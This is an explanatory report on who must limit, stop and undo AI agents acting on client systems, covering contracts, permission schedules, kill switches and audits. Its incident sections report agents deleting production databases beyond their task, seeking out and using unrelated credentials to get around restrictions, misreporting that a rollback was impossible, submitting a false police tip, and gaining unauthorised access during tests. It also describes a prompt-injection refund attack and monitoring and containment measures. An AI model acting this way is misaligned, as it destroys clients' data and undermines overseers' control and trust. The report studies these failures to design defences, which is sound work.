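# Who must contain an AI agent on a client's systems: contracts, insurance, risk registers and audits

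## AI agents on client systems and the parties who can contain them

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through software tools with little or no human approval of each step. Firms now let agents write and release software, clean up databases, issue refunds and change cloud service settings. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) puts the growth in enterprise spending on frontier AI at over 300% in 2025, but only one in five surveyed businesses reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. Several companies usually share control of an agent, and when it does damage they have to settle which of them should have contained it and which should pay.

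An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. A person sets a task in ordinary words, and software sends it to the model with a list of tools, such as "read a file" or "run a database command". The model generates a call to one of the tools, the software executes it, and the result goes back to the model, which generates the next call. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, built a minimal version for their experiments, with three tools (run a command, list what the database contains, report back) and a limit of fifteen rounds. To act on a business system, the software also needs a credential (a password, key or token that the system accepts as proof of authority). The system checks the credential and carries out the command, but it can't distinguish a mistaken command from a sensible one if the credential is valid.

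An AI agent's error can take effect without anyone acting on it, whereas a chatbot that misstates a refund policy does harm only once somebody relies on the answer. The agent's error may also not look like an error. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents a casual request to tidy a folder of five files. Two of the files were rubbish, and another was an old-looking backup that held the only copy of the live system's passwords. Three of the four agents deleted the backup along with the rubbish, but they would have passed any ordinary test of competence because the rubbish was gone.

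*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which collects 487 records of agent failures and demonstrated exploits, treats them as failures of a whole system, in which the model's behaviour combines with credentials, tool access and delegated authority. One company rarely controls all of these.

### The companies around an agent

The client is the firm whose systems, data or accounts the agent acts on. The supplier sells the agent, or operates it for the client. The model provider is the company whose AI model drives the agent, and the host is the cloud or software platform on which the agent's actions take effect. The deployer is the firm under whose authority the agent runs, and which party that is varies from deal to deal. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on proving AI losses to insurers, uses a similar test. It defines a firm as operating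 an AI system if the firm has the system in live use, builds it into a product or lets it deal with customers, even if a vendor supplies the model or the platform.

Most cases fall into two arrangements. In the client-run arrangement, the client buys an agent and runs it itself, as a software company does when its programmers use a coding agent. The client is then its own deployer. It creates the credentials and chooses settings from those the supplier offers. According to Cursor's *LLM safety and controls*, part of the documentation for a widely used coding agent, a client's administrators can set policy on which commands may run without a person's approval. Control of backups is also shared. According to Railway's *Backups*, the help page of a cloud host, customers create, schedule and delete the backups, and the host stores them.

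In the service-run arrangement, a service firm runs its own agent on the client's systems. For example, an outsourced IT provider might use an agent to install updates and close support tickets for forty clients. The service firm is both supplier and deployer, though it may have bought the underlying agent from another company. The client issues the credentials, because the accounts are its own, but it hands them to the service firm and may never see the agent's instructions or learn which model it uses. The client keeps the power to revoke the credentials and, if it has been careful, a set of backups that the agent cannot reach.

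| | Client-run | Service-run |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Client | Service firm |
| Credentials | Client issues and keeps them | Client issues them; service firm keeps and uses them |
| Configuration | Client, within the options the supplier built | Service firm |
| Model | Model provider runs it; client or supplier chooses it | Model provider runs it; service firm chooses it |
| Backups | Client schedules them; host stores them | The same, unless the client has passed the job to the service firm |

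### What containment consists of

Containment means keeping an agent's effects within agreed limits. It has three parts: limiting what the agent can do, stopping it, and undoing what it did. A company can do one of these well and have no way to do the others.

Limiting an agent happens before it acts. Plain instructions have some effect. When Qu and colleagues removed an explicit statement of scope from their prompts to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the share of runs with an out-of-scope action rose from 0% to 17.1%. But an instruction only makes an action less likely, so Leung and colleagues don't count a written policy or prompt as a boundary if the agent can still carry out the forbidden action with its tools and credentials. They do count controls such as an access rule that blocks deletions or an approval that must come from someone other than the agent.

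Even enforced limits can leave an agent able to do harm, because it needs some permissions to do its job. Kaya and colleagues ran small AI models as agents on nine kinds of database, with and without the restricted permissions that most of the databases' vendors recommend. The restrictions generally stopped agents from deleting whole tables, but on every system except one they still allowed agents to delete individual records. The researchers also planted an administrator's credential where a restricted agent might find it. Agents used it in only 24 of 4,032 trials, but they seldom found it. One model used the credential in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw it. These models were far weaker than the ones firms deploy, so the rates probably do not apply to deployed agents.

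Stopping an agent can limit damage only while the agent is still working. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that a coding agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Someone watching might have stopped it in time to save some of those files. But a single destructive command can finish before anyone can intervene, so only limits set beforehand and ways to undo the damage afterwards help.

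Undoing an agent's actions depends on copies and delays that lie outside the agent's reach. In a separate part of their study, Kaya and colleagues used a script instead of an AI to apply 22 standard mistakes to four database systems. The minimum backup that each vendor documents reversed every loss of protected records. In July 2025 an agent made by the company Replit deleted a live database during a declared freeze on changes, then told the user that a rollback was impossible, but the platform's rollback restored the data. In February 2026 an agent working for DataTalks.Club deleted a production database together with its automatic snapshots, and Amazon's support staff restored the data a day later from a snapshot they held internally. Other firms seem not to have recovered their data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*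 describes the loss of months of work on a finished season. A backup also cannot reverse a payment that has left the bank or recall an email that a customer has read.

Companies can supplement these technical measures with four business instruments. In a contract, they can agree in advance who must limit the agent, stop it and undo its actions, and who owes what if that fails. Insurance can cover part of the loss that the measures don't prevent. In its risk register, or list of risks, a firm can name the person responsible for the risk from the agent and record how much of that risk remains. An audit can provide evidence that the controls worked over a period, not just that they were documented.

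### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage their reservations, payments and vehicle records. In April 2026 it was using Cursor, a coding agent made by Anysphere, a company usually called Cursor too. The agent ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and PocketOS kept its data on Railway, a cloud platform. The arrangement was client-run, with PocketOS as client and deployer, Cursor as supplier, Anthropic as model provider and Railway as host.

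On Friday 24 April, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, the copy of the system that developers use for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes what followed in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which he posted on X the next day. The agent set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, Railway's unit of storage, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It looked for a token that would authorise the deletion and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it carried authority over everything in the account.

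The agent then sent one command to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give the platform instructions. Railway's system accepted the token and immediately deleted the volume and its backups, without requiring confirmation. By Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds. The volume held the production database, which contained the live data of PocketOS and its customers.

PocketOS restored service from its newest accessible backup, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them, and Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* and other press reports describe a 30-hour outage. That figure comes from Crane's post, where it refers to how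 long Railway had been unable to tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS was running again by then, with three months of records missing.

The records were restored on Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had the data restored within 30 minutes of finding out. Crane had alerted Cooper publicly on X within ten minutes of the deletion. If both statements are right, most of the two days were spent reaching someone who could restore the data.

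Reports give different dates for the database deletion. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* gives 24 April, which matches Crane's account, written that Saturday, that the deletion happened the previous afternoon.

Crane also published an explanation in which the agent listed the safety rules it had broken, and much of the press coverage focused on this "confession". The explanation is weak evidence of the cause, because a model generates such a text after the event, in answer to a leading question. Kaya and colleagues also found that agents' reports on damage they had caused were sometimes missing or wrong.

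Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, came out on 28 April. It confirms the command and the token but disputes some of the rest. Crane had complained that every Railway token was in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab answers that tokens could be limited to a single environment of a single project, but concedes that the process for creating one did not make this option obvious. Crane had also written that the backups were destroyed because Railway kept them on the same volume. Abdelwahab says the deletion made them look unavailable, and that Railway in any case keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer. Both agree that the central defect was that users had 48 hours to reverse a volume deletion made through Railway's dashboard, while deletions through the API were final immediately. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated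 1 May, announces that volume deletions through the API now also wait 48 hours before they become final.

### What each company could have prevented

Being able to prevent a loss is a different thing from having to pay for it, and only the first is at issue here.

PocketOS could have kept the token off the machine where the agent worked, or created one with narrower permissions. It could also have kept a recent copy of its data outside Railway. Crane replies that nothing warned him what the token could do, and that he would never have stored it had he known. Cursor's *Agent Security* says that terminal commands need a person's approval by default, but the version online in May 2026 let users switch on automatic approval if they accepted the risk. Crane does not say which setting his team used. If approval was required, somebody may have clicked the command through; if it was not, PocketOS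 had given up the one check that came before the deletion. Plenty of teams turn approvals off. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers who had all done so on machines holding credentials that reached production. Two of their agents deleted production tables, which happened to be scratch tables that nobody needed.

Cursor could have made its agent ask before using a credential unrelated to the task, or before any deletion on a live platform, whatever the user's settings. It could also have limited what the agent reads. Under the default in Cursor's *Run Modes*, the agent may open files outside the project folder without approval. Cursor describes its approval settings as "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary", which leaves someone else to build the hard boundary. Such design choices seem to matter a lot. Qu and colleagues did not test Cursor,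 but among the four products they tested, the one built to ask before continuing took out-of-scope actions in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for the others. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product.

Anthropic could have trained the model to stop and ask when a credential fails, and it knew of the model's tendency to look for another. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document that accompanies a model's release, Anthropic reported that during internal use the model had lacked the login for a task, searched for a token, found one that it knew belonged to another user, and used it. Anthropic changed Claude Code to reduce such behaviour, but PocketOS was using a different product. In the same card, Anthropic rated the model as more cautious than its predecessor about destructive steps such as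 deleting data volumes, so it had grounds to think that a deletion like the one at PocketOS had become less likely. Training can reduce the risk, but Anthropic did not control which tokens the agent could reach.

Railway could have made the deletion harmless even if every other company had made the same mistakes. It already had the 48-hour delay but had not applied it to the API, and it had notice of the gap. In the Railway support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that API deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the recovery window applied only to the dashboard.

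## What the contract permits an agent to do

The PocketOS agent found a token that Crane had created to manage web domains but that could also delete a volume. A contract that gives an agent general access to the client's systems creates a similar problem, because it does not distinguish between what the agent can reach, what the client has agreed to let it do, and what the client wants done.

The parties may agree to let an agent do much less than its credentials and tools make possible. The host's system enforces only the technical limits, regardless of the contract's terms. Holmström (2026), in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, gives the example of an agent that answers billing questions. The agent may have the technical access to change account fields, but the company may allow it only to send standard replies about invoices and require a person's approval before it waives a fee.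 Holmström adds that a model's skill at a task is no reason to let it act on the result.

The client's intention is harder to establish, since people leave most of it unsaid. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a study of coding agents, uses the term "effective mandate" for the scope of action that a reasonable user would understand themselves to have authorised, given the literal request and any explicit constraints. An agent's permissions can allow actions outside this mandate. The law firm Bristows advises clients to settle in the contract who is responsible when that happens.

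The host also has its own terms, which the client and supplier cannot override by agreement. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) argue that account holders should be able to appoint an agent to use their existing privileges, provided the agent meets safety conditions and the account holder can revoke its authority. Without such a right, a host can refuse automated use of an account even if the client has approved it.

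### Drafting the permission schedule

A permission schedule is the part of the contract that lists what the agent may do, action by action. Suppose that an online retailer hires a service firm whose agent handles refund requests. A short schedule might look like this:

| Action | What the agent may do alone | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Open the messages and orders of the customer whose request it is handling | Access to any other customer's records |
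| Write | Update the status and notes of that request | Any change to the customer's details |
| Send | Send standard replies to the address on the account | Any other message |
| Pay | Refund up to £100 to the original card, and up to £5,000 a day in total | Approval of refunds from £100 to £1,000; above that, the agent may only recommend |
| Delete | Nothing | Staff do all deletions themselves |

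The approvals get stricter as the consequences get worse. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, distinguishes read-only access from the ability to change data, and easily reversible changes from others. It recommends human approval for irreversible actions such as permanent deletions, payments and outgoing messages. The retailer's schedule relaxes this for small refunds and standard replies, where a mistake would do little harm. Foley & Lardner's *Agentic AI Liability in Autonomous Supply Chain Decisions* likewise recommends monetary thresholds for supply chain agents. The daily total guards against an agent repeating a small permitted action hundreds of times before anyone notices.

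Vorys' *Agentic AI*, a law firm's note with sample clauses, sorts actions into four classes: those the agent may take alone, those it may take after approval, those it may only recommend, and those it may neither take nor recommend. The agent needs a credential that permits the actions it may take after approval, but it doesn't need one for actions it may only recommend. If staff make every refund above £1,000 themselves, for example, the agent's credential doesn't need the power to make refunds that large.

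Some prohibitions belong in almost any schedule. Vorys suggests that an agent should never change security controls, communicate with a regulator or accept another company's legal terms. Venable's *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will* (2026) warns that a company may be bound by terms its agent accepted, even if no person clicked anything. Lander & Rogers' *Agentic AI contracts*, written in response to the PocketOS deletion, adds deleting data and changing audit logs to the list.

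An approval is useful only if the person giving it understands the request. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the reviewer should see the proposed action, its target and parameters, the evidence behind it and the expected side effects. IMDA advises keeping requests short and auditing the approvals, because people who see many harmless requests tend to stop reading them.

The parties also have to turn the schedule into working controls. Buddle Findlay's *Agentic AI* makes this point about contractual scope in general. Vorys offers a sample clause in which the supplier promises to configure the service so that the agent "cannot knowingly exceed" its limits. A client would be better off without "knowingly", because it invites an argument about what the agent knew instead of whether the control worked.

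### Warranting behaviour instead of conformity

Software suppliers commonly warrant that their product will perform to its specification. That works for a program that always gives the same output for the same input, because a tester can compare the output with the specification and expect the result to hold. Such a warranty is harder to apply to an agent, as Bristows notes, because an agent may act differently on identical requests. A specification also usually describes results, and an agent can reach the right result in an unacceptable way. If the refund agent closed every request correctly but deleted the attached complaints, it might still meet a specification about closing requests.

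Bristows proposes describing expected behaviour instead, meaning the kinds of action that fall inside and outside the agent's intended scope. For the refund agent, the description might require it to check the order before paying, leave a request open when records conflict, and stop if a credential fails. It might also forbid looking for another credential. A reviewer can check each of these in a log.

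How well an agent behaves still varies from run to run, so the supplier's warranty has to be partly statistical. *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services* (Bridge, Costales and colleagues, 2026), a set of model terms that favour the customer, ties the warranty to accuracy targets for named tasks and an agreed way of measuring them. Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026) recommends acceptance testing on an agreed set of cases, since one successful test proves little. Lander & Rogers also suggests "negative testing", which checks that the agent refuses dangerous commands such as an unapproved deletion.

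Testing can miss forbidden actions that an agent takes only rarely. If an agent takes a forbidden action with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, its chance of passing all *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An agent that misbehaves in 1% of runs passes a single test 99% of the time, and the parties need 299 tests to bring its chance of passing them all below 5%. For an agent that misbehaves in 0.1% of runs, they need about 3,000. If the retailer handles 200 requests a day, that agent would still take a forbidden action about once every five days. The test cases must also resemble the real work. Statistical targets therefore suit ordinary quality, such as how often the agent picks the right refund, but the client needs a control that blocks rare and ruinous actions.

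### A sample clause and three cases

An agent can't owe a contractual duty, so the clause has to place the duties on a company. In the retailer's contract, it could read:

> (1) The Supplier will ensure the Agent takes only the actions listed in the Schedule, within the limits stated there, and will enforce those limits with controls the Agent cannot change or bypass. (2) The Supplier will ensure the Agent takes a listed action only where a reasonable person in the Client's position would regard it as part of the task. Where this is unclear, the Agent will stop and ask. (3) Nothing the Agent reads while working extends what it may do, except an instruction from a person named in the Schedule.

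Suppose first that the agent refunds £900 without approval. This breaches paragraph 1, and the schedule and payment log are enough to prove it. The parties may still dispute whose control failed, because the retailer issued the credential. If the retailer's payment system can't cap refunds for each credential, the service firm has to build the cap into its own software. A fuller schedule would name the company that enforces each limit.

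Suppose that a manager at the retailer tells the agent to "clear the old refund requests". The agent pays all thirty, each below £100 and together worth £900, including several that staff had held back because they suspected fraud. Every payment is within the schedule, so the retailer can rely only on paragraph 2. The service firm will argue that "clear" meant "pay". The retailer has the stronger argument if the requests carried a fraud marker that the agent could read, because no reasonable manager would expect the agent to ignore it. If staff had not recorded their suspicion anywhere, the service firm's argument is stronger.

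Paragraph 2 will always leave room for this sort of dispute, but the parties can make such disputes rarer by telling the agent its scope with every task. Omitting the scope raised the rate of out-of-scope actions by at least 11.9 percentage points on every base model that Qu and colleagues compared. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, takes the effect on Claude Code as a sign that the agent was matching a familiar sentence instead of inferring limits from the task. If so, an agent is least reliable when a manager writes a short instruction, and the supplier should have its software add the relevant limits to every task, because a schedule that stays in the signed contract has no effect on the model. The parties can also turn foreseeable mistakes into breaches of paragraph 1, for example by blocking refunds on any request that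 staff have put on hold.

In the third case, a customer's message contains hidden text stating that staff have approved a goodwill refund of £95 on each of her last ten orders, and the agent pays the refunds. This is prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in material that the agent will read. It works because the model receives its instructions and its data as one body of text. Each payment is within the limits, and the agent may have been following what looked like an approval, but under paragraph 3 the message has no authority.

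A supplier will resist an absolute promise on this point. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) calls prompt injection a "fundamental, unsolved weakness" in all large language models. Bridge and colleagues define it as an "AI security incident", which may warrant its own response duties. The parties should decide whether a successful attack is itself a breach or whether the supplier is in breach only if an agreed defence was missing. The second version is easier to obtain, but the retailer then bears the loss if an attack succeeds despite all the agreed defences.

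### The rule of two

Meta's rule is meant to limit the damage on the assumption that some attacks will succeed. It considers three properties of an agent:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it can reach sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent should have at most two of them within one session. If a task needs all three, the agent should not run autonomously, and a person or another reliable check has to validate what it does.

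The refund agent has all three. It reads messages from strangers, opens order and payment records, and sends money and replies. The rule would forbid the part of the schedule that lets it pay £100 or send a reply without approval. To comply, the retailer could have staff approve every refund and reply. Or it could replace free-text messages with a form in which customers choose an order and a reason from fixed lists, so an attacker would have nowhere to write instructions. The retailer could also comply by removing the agent's access to the records, but then the agent could no longer check an order.

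A retailer might reasonably decide to break the rule here. The schedule limits the agent to the records of the customer who wrote in, so a hostile message exposes mainly the attacker's own data. The daily limit caps the financial loss, whereas the rule applies regardless of the amount at stake. But this reasoning holds only if the controls enforce those limits, and the retailer should record that it has accepted the risk.

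The rule can also be too lenient. Simon Willison, a programmer whose earlier warning about a "lethal trifecta" helped inspire the rule, objected in the online discussion *New prompt injection papers* that untrusted input combined with the power to change things can do harm even without private data. Meta itself says the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. One of Meta's examples is an internal coding agent that the rule allows to change live systems if its developers filter out untrusted data. By Crane's account, the PocketOS deletion involved no hostile text, so following the rule would not have prevented it.

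### Changes after signature

The schedule and the tests describe the agent as it was when the parties signed, but the model may change within months. Bridge and colleagues propose that the supplier notify the client promptly of any material change to the model. If a change is likely to degrade the service, the client would get advance notice and could stay on the old version or end the affected part of the agreement. The client could also "pin" a version, keeping it unchanged for at least twelve months from its release. After that, the supplier could withdraw it on 90 days' notice. A supplier that rents its model from another company can safely promise this only if that company has made the supplier a similar promise.

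Degradation is too narrow a trigger for retesting an agent. A new model might score better on every accuracy target and also be better at finding a way around a missing permission. National Law Review's *Contract Architecture* (2026) notes that a service can meet its uptime target while its outputs have materially changed. It is safer to repeat the negative tests after any change of model. Retesting is still necessary when the model is pinned, because the supplier can change the surrounding software, and Qu and colleagues found large differences between products that used the same model.

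New tools can widen an agent's reach without any change to its model or code. Lander & Rogers recommend treating the list of tools and permissions like a network configuration, so that a named person at the client, such as the chief information security officer, must sign off on each addition. If the supplier can push updates remotely, the contract should require it to notify the client, obtain the client's consent, and roll back any change the client did not approve. Mayer Brown would have the client decide which systems the agent may access and what actions it may take, but have both the client and the supplier approve material changes to models, prompts, workflows and permissions.

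Clients also widen an agent's access, often without noticing that they have made a decision. Holmström gives the example of an agent that drafts replies for staff to check, until someone adds a button that sends the draft with one click. He would require a senior business owner to approve every such step as a new authorisation, and the company to review the agent's authority again after an incident or a change of model, data or policy. The contract can support this internal procedure by providing that a wider permission takes effect only when the named approver has signed. The client should be able to narrow the agent's permissions alone and at once.

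These arrangements lapse if nobody checks them. Stoel Rives' *Securing and Contracting Agentic AI* says most contracts sit in a file until a dispute or termination, and recommends regular review. Official guidance also dates quickly. IMDA updated its framework four months after publishing it, and according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the new version includes practices for third-party agents.

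### What narrow permissions cost

One objection to requiring human approval is that an agent that keeps asking for permission gives people back the work the client bought it to do. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every workflow is impractical at scale. Meta concedes that its rule is a poor fit for some uses people want, such as background processes, because there is no convenient moment for a person to step in.

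The objection is much stronger against approvals than against limits on access. An agent loses nothing when the client removes a permission that its task doesn't require, and the parties can identify these permissions. For coding agents, *Aletheia* (2026) describes a method that removes one requested permission at a time and checks whether the software the agent produces still passes its functional tests. If it does, the permission was unnecessary for that task, though a rarer task might still need it.

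Approvals take staff time, but the schedule controls how much. If staff spend two minutes on each of the retailer's 200 daily requests, approving them all takes almost seven hours. If only requests above £100 need approval, and one in twenty is that large, approvals take twenty minutes. The retailer can raise the threshold as it gathers evidence, which is how Holmström thinks an agent should gain autonomy.

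Loose permissions can also lead firms to use an agent less, because they fear its mistakes. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had slowed their adoption of AI over concerns about errors and malfunctions. The survey doesn't show that tighter permissions would have changed their minds, but it suggests that the fair comparison for a limited agent is often an agent the firm is too worried to use.

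## What stopping an agent takes

Narrow permissions limit the harm an agent can do, but it can still misuse the permissions its job requires, and then someone has to stop it. A firm has a halt capability if it has tested that it can stop an agent's actions within a known time. Sumeet Chabria, a former technology executive at Bank of America, says in American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* that "a kill switch you haven't tested in production isn't a control." An untested switch may stop the wrong program, or take an hour to stop an agent that finishes in a minute.

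### Pausing, revoking, shutting down and rolling back

People use "stop" for several different measures. Suppose an agent that merges duplicate customer records for an online retailer has begun merging the records of different people who share a name.

| Measure | What it does | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Holds the agent before its next action and keeps its place in the task | Credentials that still work; jobs already handed to other systems |
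| Revoke access | Makes the host refuse the agent's credential | A running agent that may try another route; jobs the host has already accepted |
| Shut down | Ends the agent's program | A valid credential that other software can use; queued jobs; any schedule that restarts the agent |
| Roll back | Returns the data to an earlier state | The agent itself, which may make the same change again |

A pause suits a case where it is unclear whether the merges are right, because the agent can resume if they are. If they are wrong, the retailer also needs the other three measures. The rollback comes last because an agent that is still running would mistake the restored records for duplicates and merge them again.

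*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors, says that people should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent at any point. It advises developers to build these controls outside the agent's reasoning, where the agent can't tamper with them. A typed message telling the agent to stop doesn't meet this standard, because it works only if the model follows it. The software that runs the agent can enforce a pause by not executing the next tool call. Keeping the controls separate would matter even more if capable agents came to resist shutdown, as some researchers fear.

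### From the first wrong action to restored data

Somebody first has to notice the problem. Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, told American Banker that most institutions using AI have no "trip wires" defining abnormal behaviour, so nobody would stop the AI until the damage was done. For the merging agent, a trip wire might be any merge of two records with different dates of birth. The check should run separately from the agent because the agent's own reports may be wrong. Casper and Mindermann describe an IBM framework, AGENTSAFE, in which auxiliary agents monitor the main one for this reason.

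Then someone has to decide to stop the agent, or a rule that someone wrote beforehand has to trigger the stop. The decision can take longer than it should, because stopping the agent causes problems of its own. If a bank pulls an AI system out of fraud screening with nothing to replace it, the bank must either let payments through unscreened or hold them all. Meghji therefore recommends graduated controls: slow the system down, restrict it, put a person in the loop, and finally stop it completely. AGENTSAFE has a similar "containment ladder", which starts by limiting the rate of tool calls and ends with a kill switch that cannot be undone. Chabria advises settling in advance who has the authority to stop the agent, what triggers a stop, what the fallback is, and who tells the regulator and the customer. With those answers in writing, a technician on night duty can act without waking a manager.

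Revoking an agent's credential is quick if the agent has its own. If it shares one with other software, revocation breaks that software too, so staff may hesitate. Some systems also accept a revoked token until it expires, because they check only its signature and expiry date, not whether the issuer has revoked it. A service firm that runs one agent for forty clients needs a separate revocation for each client unless it can stop the agent from its own systems.

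An agent whose credential fails may look for another, as the PocketOS agent did. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several cases in which its Claude models worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. In one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), a model found working access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to query the server behind the map. Revoking a credential is therefore a weak way to stop an agent that can reach others, so someone should shut down its program at the same time.

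Work may continue after the agent is stopped. The host may have accepted sixty merges that it has not yet carried out, and the agent may have scheduled a job for midnight or started sub-agents with their own credentials. Staff can cancel these only if they have a list, so the software should record each job and sub-agent when the agent creates it. Casper and Mindermann mention ending sub-agents and background tasks as part of retiring an agent, but leave how to do that safely to future research.

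The systems then have to reach a safe state, one that is consistent and stays so without the agent. An abrupt stop can leave a merge half done, with the orders moved to one record and the addresses still on the other, or a refund that the records show as paid but the bank never received. Staff need to finish or reverse each half-done job and hand the agent's work to people or older software. They should save the logs before cleaning up. Tencent Cloud's agent service, for instance, wipes a session's memory when the session ends. This stops one session from contaminating the next but could destroy evidence unless a copy exists elsewhere.

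Restoring the data comes last. Returning the whole database to its state before the first bad merge is simple, but it erases every genuine order and correction made since. Reversing only the agent's changes preserves them, provided the software saved each record's earlier contents. Google Cloud has proposed "agent undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that staff can reverse them as a unit. Separating 400 merged records by hand, at five minutes each, would take staff about 33 hours.

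### How many actions come before the stop

A short formula gives the number of actions an agent takes before a halt takes effect:

> actions before the stop = action rate × (detection time + decision time + revocation time + drain time)

Detection time runs from the first wrong action until someone notices. Decision time runs from then until someone orders the stop, and revocation time runs from that order until the host refuses the agent's credential. Drain time is how long it takes for jobs already accepted to finish or for staff to cancel them. The formula excludes the time needed to reach a safe state and restore data because it affects how long the disruption lasts, not the number of wrong actions.

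Suppose the merging agent makes 20 changes a minute. After twelve minutes a customer rings to say she can see a stranger's orders. The support desk needs four minutes to find a manager who will order a stop, the revocation takes one minute, and the queue takes three minutes to empty.

| Step | Minutes | Changes made |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 12 | 240 |
| Decision | 4 | 80 |
| Revocation | 1 | 20 |
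| Drain | 3 | 60 |
| Total | 20 | 400 |

A faster kill switch would reduce only the smallest number in this table, and even instant revocation would prevent only 20 changes. Letting the support desk order the stop itself, in one minute instead of four, would prevent 60. A trip wire that raised the alarm after two minutes would prevent 200.

The retailer could also slow the agent down. At five changes a minute, the agent would make 100 changes in the twenty minutes it takes to halt it, but every ordinary job would take four times as long. Slowing the agent helps less if the alarm depends on the number of wrong changes, because a slower agent takes longer to set it off.

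The rate in the formula is the combined rate of everything the agent has started. If it has started three copies of itself, each as fast as the original, the total is 1,600 changes. Meghji imagines an agent that takes a thousand actions in 20 seconds. If halting it took twenty minutes, it would complete 60,000 actions first. His real example is the trading firm Knight Capital, which in August 2012 accidentally reactivated an old program that made millions of mistaken trades. The firm lost $440 million within 45 minutes. The program was conventional software, not an AI agent, but the same arithmetic applies, and each minute of delay cost Knight almost $10 million on average.

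The formula is approximate. It assumes a constant rate, but a queue of sixty jobs makes sixty changes however fast it empties. It also counts all actions alike. If one merge in ten is wrong, the 400 changes include about 40 errors, and staff may take longer to find the errors than to correct them.

### When detection takes months

In the retailer's case, a customer complained within minutes. But an agent's mistake may produce no complaint, and detection can then take longer than all the other steps combined.

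At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, and submitted the form. Anthropic's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, making purchases, entering personal data and making destructive submissions, but not submitting forms in general.

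Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. (Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic's own report gives 8 October.) The police called the delay "unacceptable". They had not noticed the tip themselves because it had gone to spam. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they found it in the website's records only after Anthropic told them. The spam filter prevented harm to the investigation, but it also kept the tip from investigators, who were the people most likely to have complained.

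The case comes from a test, and Anthropic says it and the other incidents in the report had minimal real-world impact. But the same delay could occur at a business whose agent fills in forms on other companies' sites. An agent that repeated a mistake once an hour for 72 days would make it 1,728 times, over four times as many as the merging agent's 400 changes. Cutting the time it takes to revoke the agent's access from a minute to a second would make no noticeable difference to that total.

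Another Anthropic report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), shows that keeping records is not enough to detect a problem. It describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what the models had done. The fourth dated from January 2026, but Anthropic identified it only in August because the first search had missed a set of transcripts. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found no other case as serious as the four.

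Anthropic published that result on 9 September and found the police tip nineteen days later. The tip does not contradict the result, because Anthropic considers it much less serious than the break-ins, but a search for one kind of misconduct can easily miss another. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has since built tools that blocked all the reported cases in tests, though this is limited evidence that they would block new ones. Anthropic has also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works reliably. That is a sensible response to slow detection, but a business whose agent needs the internet to do its job could not do the same for long.

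### One irreversible call

Now suppose an agent sends a single command to delete the retailer's archive of old orders, and the host carries it out immediately and permanently. Detection time starts with the first wrong action, so at least one wrong action always comes before the stop, and here one is enough to destroy the archive. If the retailer cut its response from twenty minutes to one second, it would prevent a second deletion but still lose the archive.

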